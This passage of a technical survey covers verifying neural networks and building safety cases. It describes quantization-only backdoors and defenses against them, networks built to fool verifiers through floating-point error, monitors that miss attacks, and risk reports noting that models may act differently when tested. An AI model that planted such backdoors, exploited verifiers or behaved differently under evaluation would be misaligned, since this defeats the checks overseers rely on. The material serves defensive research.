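Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. Nobody picks a random trigger in deceptive alignment, so their positive results may not carry over. However, the developer can examine the whole training process, unlike the defender in the game.

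### Behavior that appears only after quantization

Someone can also alter a model so that it behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. Unlike ordinary quantization damage, this is deliberate. The misbehavior can occur on ordinary requests, without a trigger phrase, so testing the quantized model may reveal it, but testing the full-precision model would not.

Defenders here can compare the misbehaving model with a version that behaves well, which they can't do in Christiano and colleagues' game. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) calculate how quantization changes the weights, subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights, and quantize the result. They report that this method, QVec, reduced attack success to nearly zero in image classifiers while preserving most of their accuracy.

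In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compare the computations of the full-precision and quantized models instead of their weights. Using 50 harmless prompts, they give corresponding parts of both models the same input and measure how the outputs differ. They then find the main directions of these differences and add a correction that restores the full-precision output along them. This requires no examples of the harmful behavior.

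The ReQOR experiments tested four models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters against three attacks. The attacks made the quantized models insert unwanted content, refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. Without a defense, average attack success rates for harmful requests ranged from 78% to 92%. The full ReQOR correction reduced average success to below 4% in most settings for all three behaviors, and to 11.3% in the worst case. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points higher with the correction than for the undefended quantized models.

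QuantGuard, a defense that adjusts how weights are rounded, was about as effective in most of these settings, and adding a suitable amount of random noise to the weights was too. QVec also suppressed the attacks but lowered MMLU scores by 4.9 to 11.4 points. Seo and colleagues used the same correction strength for every model, while QVec's published procedure searches for one that preserves accuracy, so QVec may lower scores less in practice.

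The defenses differed much more on another type of attack.

| Defense | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Random noise | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, all measured directions | 0.3% | 64.0% |

In three of the earlier settings, Seo and colleagues also tested which directions mattered. Correcting the 32 largest directions in each part of the model eliminated the attacks, but when 32 random directions were corrected instead, the attacks still succeeded 12% to 85% of the time. Correcting only the 32 largest directions raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes, while the full correction raised it to 4.90. They did not test attacks designed to get around this defense.

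## Which discretizations can guarantee that no dangerous behavior is lost?

A discretization loses no dangerous behavior if its abstract model over-approximates the network, meaning that the model includes every transition the network can make and labels a cell dangerous if any state in it is dangerous. This is hard to prove because it must hold for every state in every cell. Current tools can prove it for image classifiers and small controllers, but not yet for whole language models under realistic changes to their input.

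### Why over-approximation is enough

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) describes the standard theory in terms of two maps. An abstraction map *α* takes concrete states to abstract ones, and a concretization map *γ* takes each abstract state back to a set of concrete ones. When the abstract states are cells, *α*(*h*) is the cell that contains the internal state *h*, and *γ*(*q*) is the set of all states in cell *q*. Every state *h* belongs to *γ*(*α*(*h*)), so mapping a state to its cell and back never loses that state, though it usually adds others.

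An abstract model over-approximates the network on a set of permitted inputs if it meets three conditions:

- The network's starting state lies in a starting cell of the abstract model.
- Whenever some state in cell *q* moves to a state *h*′ on a permitted input, the abstract model has a transition from *q* to *α*(*h*′) on that input.
- Every cell that contains a dangerous state has the label "dangerous".

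If the abstract model cannot reach a dangerous cell, the network cannot reach a dangerous state. To prove this, suppose the network can reach a dangerous state by passing through *h*_0, *h*_1, …, *h*_*t*. Then *α*(*h*_0) is a starting cell, the abstract model can move from each *α*(*h*_*i*) to *α*(*h*_(*i*+1)), and *α*(*h*_*t*) has the label "dangerous", so the abstract model can reach a dangerous cell too.

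The abstract model can indicate a danger that the network does not have. Suppose the permitted inputs to the one-dimensional toy network only produce values of *h* above 0.74. The network then never enters the dangerous interval from 0.730 to 0.731. But the two-cell version puts these values in the same upper cell as the dangerous ones, so it still indicates a possible danger.

Most of the extraction methods described earlier fail at least one condition. Deleting a rare transition violates the second condition, and so does building a model only from recorded transitions if the recordings missed any. Majority labelling can violate the third.

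### Refining the toy network

Counterexample-guided refinement reduces false alarms without giving up the guarantee. The verifier searches the abstract model for a path to a dangerous cell. If there is none, the network is safe. Otherwise the verifier runs the network to check whether the danger is real. If the network doesn't behave that way, the counterexample is spurious, so the verifier splits the cells involved and searches again.

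When the permitted values are above 0.74, five halvings are enough. The verifier splits the upper cell at 0.75, then keeps splitting the part that contains the dangerous interval, at 0.625, 0.6875, 0.71875 and about 0.734. The last split puts the dangerous interval and the permitted values in different cells, so the verifier can prove the network safe with seven cells.

Now suppose *h* can take any value from 0 to 1, including the dangerous ones. Before each split, the verifier tests the midpoint of the flagged cell. The first six midpoints are safe, but the seventh, at about 0.7305, is dangerous, so the verifier has found an actual fault. If it keeps halving cells to locate the whole dangerous interval, it gets the following results.

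| Halvings of the upper cell | Total width flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0.0078 | 12.8% |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 51.2% |

After nine halvings, each flagged cell is slightly narrower than the dangerous interval. Two cells remain flagged because a boundary happens to fall inside the interval. The model has 13 cells, whereas a uniform grid of the same fineness would have 1,024.

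Uniform grids quickly become too large to use as the number of dimensions grows. With cells 0.001 wide, a grid has 1,000 cells in one dimension, 10^9 in three, and 10^12,288 in the 4,096 dimensions of one Gaperon-8B activation. Splitting only the flagged cells avoids creating most of these cells if the dangerous states fill one small box. It helps much less if safe and dangerous states meet along a diagonal surface. In three dimensions, such a surface passes through on the order of a million cells, and each further dimension multiplies that number by about 1,000.

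### Matching the network in both directions

A bisimulation avoids the false alarms of an over-approximation. It pairs states of the network with states of the abstract model. Paired states give the same output, and when either system takes a step, the other can take one on the same input so that the resulting states are also paired. If the outputs show whether a state is dangerous, the abstract model is safe exactly when the network is.

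In a deterministic network, two states are bisimilar exactly when they produce the same outputs for all future inputs, which is Kolen's definition of equivalence. A finite model can therefore be exactly bisimilar to the network only if the network's reachable states fall into finitely many equivalence classes. An ideal network that counts without limit has infinitely many.

Approximate bisimulation lets paired states differ by up to a tolerance *ε*. In the notation of the error-growth bound given earlier, each step stretches distances by at most *L* and rounding adds at most *r*. Two systems within *ε* of each other before a step are therefore at most *Lε* + *r* apart afterward. This is no more than *ε* if

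*r* ≤ (1 − *L*)*ε*.

The network is stable if *L* is below 1, meaning that any two runs with the same inputs keep moving closer together. If its states also stay in a bounded region, then for any tolerance *ε* there is a finite model that stays within *ε* of the network forever. To prove safety with such a model, the analyst enlarges the dangerous region by *ε* on every side and shows that the model never enters the enlarged region.

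This can still take many cells. In the earlier example with *L* = 0.8, *r* had to be 0.0001 to keep the error within half the width of the toy network's dangerous interval, which takes 5,000 cells in one dimension and 125 billion in three.

Stability doesn't guarantee that a particular verification method will work, either. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, describe a two-dimensional system that rotates its state and shrinks it by about 15% at each step. If every input lies between −*ε* and *ε*, the true state stays within about 4.7*ε* of zero. A verifier that encloses the possible states in an upright box needs a larger box after each rotation. After 50 steps, the box extends more than 22,000*ε* in each direction. Disks don't have this problem, because a rotated disk keeps its shape and size.

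Boxes work better for Mamba and other recurrent models whose state values never mix or change sign from one step to the next. In these models, carrying the box forward adds no error beyond the error from bounding each step's coefficients. Xie and Alanwar use this to certify some small models however many times a passage is repeated, even if an attacker alters each copy slightly differently.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues against training language models to be stable by imposing a global limit on how fast their output can change. Multiplying such limits across layers greatly overestimates the possible rate of change. The limits also prevent the sharp attention that a transformer needs to carry out algorithms.

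### What current verifiers do

Modern verifiers track sets of possible internal states rather than building a fixed grid. They start with a set of permitted inputs and compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every state those inputs could produce. If the final set contains no forbidden output, no permitted input can produce one.

The simplest method represents each number by an interval with a lower and upper limit. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both copy it, and the output is their difference. The true output is always zero, but the interval method treats the neurons as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Linear bounds avoid this by expressing each neuron in terms of the input, so the two copies of *x* cancel. Zonotopes also track such relationships. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a center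 plus movements along a list of directions.

Linear bounds lose precision at nonlinear steps. A ReLU unit, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input *x* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the verifier has to allow for any output between 0 and (*x* + 1)/2. If this is too imprecise, the verifier treats *x* below zero and *x* above zero as separate cases, because the unit is exactly linear in each. This method, called branch and bound, is a form of refinement that splits only the neurons that matter for the property. In the worst case, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

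The annual neural network verification competition is a good guide to what these tools can do. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows some of the networks described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

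| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within its safety limits from every certified state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets set rules over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
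| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate is weak evidence about networks in general, because participants proposed the problems and voted on which ones to include. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny because their developers cut layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

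Most of the image problems concern small changes to one picture, so a proof for one picture doesn't cover others. The control-system certificates cover the whole bounded state space, but those systems have only two to six dimensions.

### How far verification reaches into language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, from input to output. They allowed each number in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, to change by 0.001 to 0.002. That is 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbor, so the guarantee does not cover a text with even one word changed.

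The result also isn't a complete proof, because across several layers the method relies on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests, which supports the estimate but does not prove that it holds everywhere in the region.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested simplified internal states more directly in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They bounded the worst-case difference between a language model's layers and the sparse networks that researchers use to interpret them. For each word in a sentence, they collected the embeddings of its synonyms, so that one set covered every combination of replacements. They ran samples from this set through the model and enclosed the resulting internal states at each layer. A verifier then computed an upper limit on the worst-case difference between the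 sparse network's output and what it was supposed to reproduce, and attacks gave a lower limit.

For an early layer of GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder's largest error in any one number was typically below 1, comparable to how much the synonyms changed the model's own activations. Both the upper and lower limits on this error rose in later layers, so the increase was not just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its upper limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording.

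These bounds cover the states inside the enclosing sets, but Ladner and Althoff could not prove that the sets contain everything the model could produce, because verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. They propose verifying each layer separately and showing that its possible outputs fit inside the set already verified for the next layer. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the sets were still about five times too small.

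### Checking the verifier

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or omitted a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "safe" is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. Proof-producing verifiers therefore record their reasoning in a form that a separate program can check. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, users then need to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier. Such checks matter more as AI systems write the verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, took two months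 to build with an AI coding agent and had no wrong answers recorded against it.

Proofs still take a lot of computing resources. *PICID* (2025) reports that only a few verifiers produce them. The only formally verified proof checker lacks support for basic optimizations, which limits it to small networks. Proofs also tend to be extremely large. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

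In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a safety proof with two parts. One part proves that a smaller abstract network is safe, and the other proves that this network over-approximates the original. To build the abstract network, they remove neurons with similar ranges and add the range of their possible effects to the next layer. For example, if a neuron's value is always between 0.4 and 0.5 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, the interval from 0.8 to 1.0 can replace it. No behavior of the original network is lost, because the neuron's true contribution always lies in that interval. The proposal was preliminary and had not been tested for speed.

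### Proofs built from explanations

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to attend most to the largest number and copy it. The position of each number hardly mattered.

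The researchers turned this explanation into proofs of a minimum accuracy. Each proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, a proof that treats position as unimportant has to bound how much position could lower the accuracy. They could then check a much smaller set of sequences, each with at most three different numbers, instead of all 16.8 million possible inputs. The shortest proof below uses more of the explanation.

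| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee gets weaker because small unexplained errors in different parts of the network could all combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues identify this as a central obstacle to larger proofs.

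Such proofs are also weaker than a safety guarantee, because they bound an average. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows wrong answers on almost 790,000 inputs, and an attacker could choose any of them. The method works for other scores, including one that counts dangerous outputs, but to rule out danger it would have to prove that 100% of outputs are safe.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. It also cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used verification for a similar purpose. They studied two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had both described as detecting repeated words. With changes of up to 0.0005 in the embeddings, one head provably kept attending most to the same token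 in all 60 test sentences, but the proof succeeded for the other head in only one sentence. These first-layer proofs don't need the sampled error term.

### Proofs about real numbers and proofs about computers

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in 64-bit floating point but 0 in 32-bit floating point, which cannot store 2^24 + 1.

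*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used this gap to show that two verifiers could give false guarantees. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and misbehave only under certain conditions. These networks misled every verifier tested. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing a different network from the one that runs.

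Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters in a network that nobody has tampered with. The study used an existing certifier that had been formally proved correct for real-number arithmetic. It certifies an image if the network's top score exceeds every other score by more than a sensitivity constant times the permitted change to the image. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that were within the certified distance of each other but that the network classified differently.

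| Arithmetic | Certified distances at which Murray found failures |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |

At 32 bits, these distances are far too small to matter in practice. At the distances people normally certify, between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray found no failures on ordinary test images. But the certifier never checks how large the rounding errors are, so an attacker who controls the weights can make them large. Murray added a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and canceled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so smaller differences disappear. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them wrongly.

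Murray solves this by requiring a larger lead, to allow for the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere in the certified region. This stricter requirement eliminated few certificates on most of the networks tested. So far, the method covers simple feed-forward networks but not transformers.

The table also shows why a proof at one precision may fail at another. The same weights produced failures at distances thousands of times larger in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits creates a different network. A proof for the original carries over only if someone also bounds the difference between the two networks on every permitted input, and the property holds by more than that difference. Otherwise, the quantized network needs its own proof. The attacks described earlier, in which a model misbehaves only after quantization, exploit the difference between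 the two networks.

Lower precision can also make verification easier, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't exceed the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, as a possible way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network.

### Writing down what "dangerous" means

A verifier needs exact sets of permitted inputs and forbidden outputs. Engineers can write these down for an aircraft system, where the inputs are physical measurements and the only outputs are five possible pieces of advice. These sets are much harder to write down for a system that reads and writes text.

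Specifying the permitted inputs is difficult even before defining harm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, so no verifier can check them one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* therefore concludes that the inputs need a compact formal description, such as a pattern that an automaton can recognize. The set of all requests for help with a crime has no such description.

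safeNLP, a set of problems in the 2026 competition, illustrates one workaround. Part of it tests whether a small network recognizes when a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The designers generated paraphrases of each question, converted each paraphrase to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then has to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. But a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may lie outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that converts sentences to numbers, or show that the chatbot will answer truthfully.

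Forbidden outputs are just as difficult to formalize. An analyst can forbid an exact phrase, but a model could express the same idea in other words. Using a second model to decide which outputs are harmful makes the definition precise, but the proof then covers only what that model classifies as harmful. Some rules for AI agents are easier to formalize because they concern recorded actions. For instance, an automaton can express the rule that an agent must never make a payment before the user approves it.

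An exact bisimulation preserves every output, so an analyst can use it to build the abstract model without defining which behavior is dangerous. The analyst still needs that definition to prove that the model is safe, or to label the cells of an over-approximation. In the toy network, the dangerous interval was known from the start, but in a language model an analyst would first have to work out which internal states can lead to harm.

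## What fidelity guarantee would a safety case need?

The guarantee needed depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is only that a harm is uncommon in ordinary use, agreement between the abstract model and the network on a large enough sample may be enough. If the claim is that no attacker can cause the harm, the abstract model has to include every way the harm could happen, on every input an attacker could send. Nobody can yet show that an abstract model of a large language model does this.

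### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of parts in a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack". Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

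When a safety case relies on an abstract model, the weak part is usually the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A developer might claim that an assistant never reveals a password, on the evidence that an automaton matched the assistant on 10,000 conversations. The developer still has to explain why those conversations are evidence about any others, and why the remaining disagreements between the automaton and the assistant can't include a revealed password.

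Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases. They can usually specify a system before building it, and the case stays valid until the design changes. Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder with AI. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. They often have no certified system to compare it with, so they argue that it is no worse than what people already use. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice and its tests no longer apply.

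A company could make the comparative argument for a compressed assistant by showing that it is no more dangerous than the 16-bit version. This is easier than showing that the assistant is safe, but the compressed assistant may still have every fault of the 16-bit version.

An abstract model always simplifies, so some of what it implies about the network is false. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and ask developers to show that each one is true enough for the decision at hand. The two-cell toy network with majority labels is true enough for predicting a typical output but useless for deciding whether a dangerous output can occur.

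### How developers and reviewers use safety cases

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

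In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to detect misalignment, since the model might behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the tests had missed. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is a form of agreement on samples, so it is good evidence about ordinary use but weak evidence about a trigger that nobody has tried.

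Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. For example, a survey about how people used the model had a small sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations.

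Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Rare and triggered behaviors fall under this second, weaker claim.

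External reviews also differ in how much the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

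*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the greater need is for more published evidence. If a developer relied on an abstract model, useful evidence would include the cell boundaries and labels, the inputs used to build them, and every known disagreement with the network. Outsiders could then look for dangerous states in cells labeled "safe", which they can't do with only a published agreement rate.

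### Five guarantees, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks five guarantees by how strongly they support a claim about dangerous behavior. A named hazard is a specific kind of harm that the developer defined in advance.

| Guarantee | Rare behavior | Off-distribution inputs | Adversarially triggered behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on samples | Limits how often the two models disagree | No support | No support |
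| Agreement under bounded shift | Gives a looser limit | Gives a limit if no input becomes more than *W* times as likely | No support |
| Preservation under intervention | Shows that the states tested have the predicted effects | Some support, if the network still works the same way | Little support unless the tests include the triggered state |
| One-sided worst-case coverage of a named hazard | Misses no case of that hazard | Misses none within the stated inputs | Misses none within the stated inputs |
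| Exact equivalence | Preserves all behavior | Preserves all behavior within the stated inputs | Preserves all behavior within the stated inputs |

Whether agreement on samples is enough depends on how much harm a disagreement could cause. After 10,000 matches in a row, the abstract model and the network could still disagree in about three of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. A developer might accept bad restaurant recommendations at that rate, but not answers that help someone make a biological weapon.

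A bounded shift in the inputs allows for new users or topics, but attackers can exceed the bound by sending the same very unlikely input every time. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model, meaning a description of what an attacker can do, which can't be inferred from natural changes in the inputs.

Preservation under intervention is the hardest to rank because it concerns how the network produces its outputs, not how often they match. Testers can try only a sample of swaps, so even a perfect score does not bound disagreement under a shift. This guarantee works best alongside agreement tests, as a reason to expect the agreement to continue.

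Of the five guarantees, one-sided coverage, which an over-approximation provides, is the weakest that can support a claim that attackers cannot cause a harm. An abstract model that flags every input also provides it, so the developer has to report the false-alarm rate too.

Exact equivalence is more than most safety cases need, since it requires the abstract model to reproduce every harmless output as well.

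### A worked argument for a compressed assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant on its own servers and stores the key-value cache at 4 bits to save memory. It also uses ReGA, the discrete-state monitor described earlier, to block harmful conversations. The company wants to claim that the assistant will not give anyone working instructions for a cyberattack. Its safety case has to cover both the rounding, which can change what the assistant does, and ReGA's clusters, which affect only what the monitor can detect.

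| Step in the argument | Can today's evidence fill it? |
|---|---|
| Name the hazard | Partly |
| Show that errors fall on the cautious side | No |
| State which inputs the argument covers | Yes for ordinary use, no for attackers |
| Show that the analyzed model is the deployed one, at its deployed precision | Yes, if the company controls the servers |
| Say what happens in states the abstraction does not cover | Partly |

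"Working instructions for a cyberattack" is too vague to test, so the company could define the hazard as whatever a second language model flags. The judge that Xu and colleagues used for refusals disagreed with human labels 6% of the time. That error rate is acceptable for comparing refusal rates, but far too high for measuring a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses. People would have to check the flagged responses and a sample of the others.

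The second step is the hardest to establish. ReGA scores each cluster by its share of safe examples, so a cluster with 999 safe examples and one harmful one gets a score of 0.999, though it would be classed as dangerous under a more cautious rule. The company could adopt such a rule, but the monitor might then block many harmless conversations, and the rule would still account only for the harmful examples the company had collected. ReGA missed most attacks in tests. To offer more than a measured catch rate, the company would need a proof covering every state in every cluster that the monitor treats as safe, and current verifiers can't provide one for a whole language model.

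Rounding the cache can also wrongly add or remove refusals, as it did in Mistral-7B. A cautious form of compression would only add refusals, but no quantization method described so far comes with a proof that it does this.

For ordinary use, the company can say exactly which inputs it means, such as a random sample of last month's conversations. It should also list the changes that would make the evidence out of date, such as a new language, much longer conversations or access to new tools. It has no similar way to describe everything an attacker might type. If the company hires people to attack the assistant and they fail, it can say who tried, how long they spent and what access they had. Their failure is useful evidence, but they will have tried only a sample of the possible attacks.

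For the fourth step, the company should build the clusters from the states of the 4-bit model as it runs in production, with the same software and number format, and repeat the tests after any change. The number format matters even when the number of bits stays the same, as the tests of Qwen-2.5-7B at 8 bits showed.

A company that rents its model usually cannot do this, because it doesn't see the internal states and may not know what precision the supplier uses. Barrett and colleagues encountered a related problem when they considered a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which customers could include in their own safety cases. AI developers do not currently provide these.

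Finally, the company would need something like Henzinger and colleagues' boxes to detect states unlike any it used to build the clusters, because ReGA would assign even those states to a known cluster.

The system would then need a rule for handling unknown states. It could refuse to answer, but many unfamiliar requests are harmless. It could rerun the conversation at 16 bits, which means recomputing the whole cache from the text, because the original values cannot be recovered from the rounded ones. It could also send the conversation to a human reviewer, but if 1% of a million daily conversations produced unknown states, reviewers would have 10,000 to read every day.

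With today's evidence, the company could defend a claim about how often the assistant gives such instructions in ordinary use, at this precision and on this software, but not its intended claim that the assistant will not give them to anyone.

### Why a complete explanation cannot be short

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that if a model performs well in a complex environment, an explanation that captures everything it does cannot be short. If the company used such an explanation for the second step, the explanation would have to be long for a model of this kind.

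They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output when given the input, which is known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Performance is the model's log-perplexity, −log *Q*(*y*|*x*), where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output *y* for input *x*. Lower is better. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, and averaging over the environment, the result is

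log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the output given the input.

All three quantities are in bits. The idea behind the inequality comes from data compression. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode the correct output in about as many bits as its log-perplexity. The explanation and the encoded output together work as a program that produces the output, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest such program.

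For example, suppose the shortest program for a correct answer takes 10,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity on that answer is 3,000 bits. The explanation then needs about 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters at 7 bits each. That is only half a page, but it explains the model's response to just one prompt, and an explanation of the whole model has to work for every prompt. If 1,000 such answers have no structure in common, then by the same reasoning, explaining all of them takes about a million characters.

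We can't use the inequality to work out how long an explanation of a real model must be, because the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible to calculate. But the inequality does apply to internal states as well as outputs because, as Suzuki and Wang point out, we can attach the values of the internal states to the output and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

A safety case for one hazard avoids this limit if it explains only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the assistant's response contains instructions for a cyberattack, instead of the full response. A very short program can print either answer, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most a small constant, and the theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation. One may still not exist, because the rule that separates harmful responses from harmless ones could be complicated.

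The theorem also doesn't apply to over-approximations, because they don't reproduce the model's exact probabilities. For example, "no danger occurs when *h* is below 0.730" is true of the toy network and very short, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. Suzuki and Wang leave only partly faithful explanations to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

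### Extracting programs and proving them safe

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by replacing the network with ordinary code. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed having an AI learn a task, extracting what it has learned as code, and proving that the code meets a specification. A simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

David Dalrymple and colleagues have set out a broader program called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes this work among its research priorities, which were drawn up with more than 100 conference participants.

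The best argument for extraction is that the fidelity problem disappears if the extracted program replaces the network. For example, Michaud and colleagues' proof about their extracted addition program doesn't cover the original network, but it doesn't need to once the program does the addition. If the extraction misses something the network could do, the program may be less capable, but the proof about it still holds. These proofs are also getting easier to write, now that models such as GPT-6 Astra can generate them.

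One objection is that many useful skills may not have a compact program. Song and colleagues compare this to a physicist who could write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognize their own mother. They therefore describe extraction as suitable for part of what a model knows. Suzuki and Wang's result also supports this objection, since a program that exactly reproduced a good language model would have to be long. The evidence so far comes from small networks, and even there Michaud and colleagues' system failed on nearly half its tasks.

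Another objection is that a safety proof depends on the specification and the model of the world. A proof can show that a program never sends a certain command, but whether that prevents harm depends on what the command does outside the computer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that models of the world with formal guarantees are still difficult to build. They also state that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

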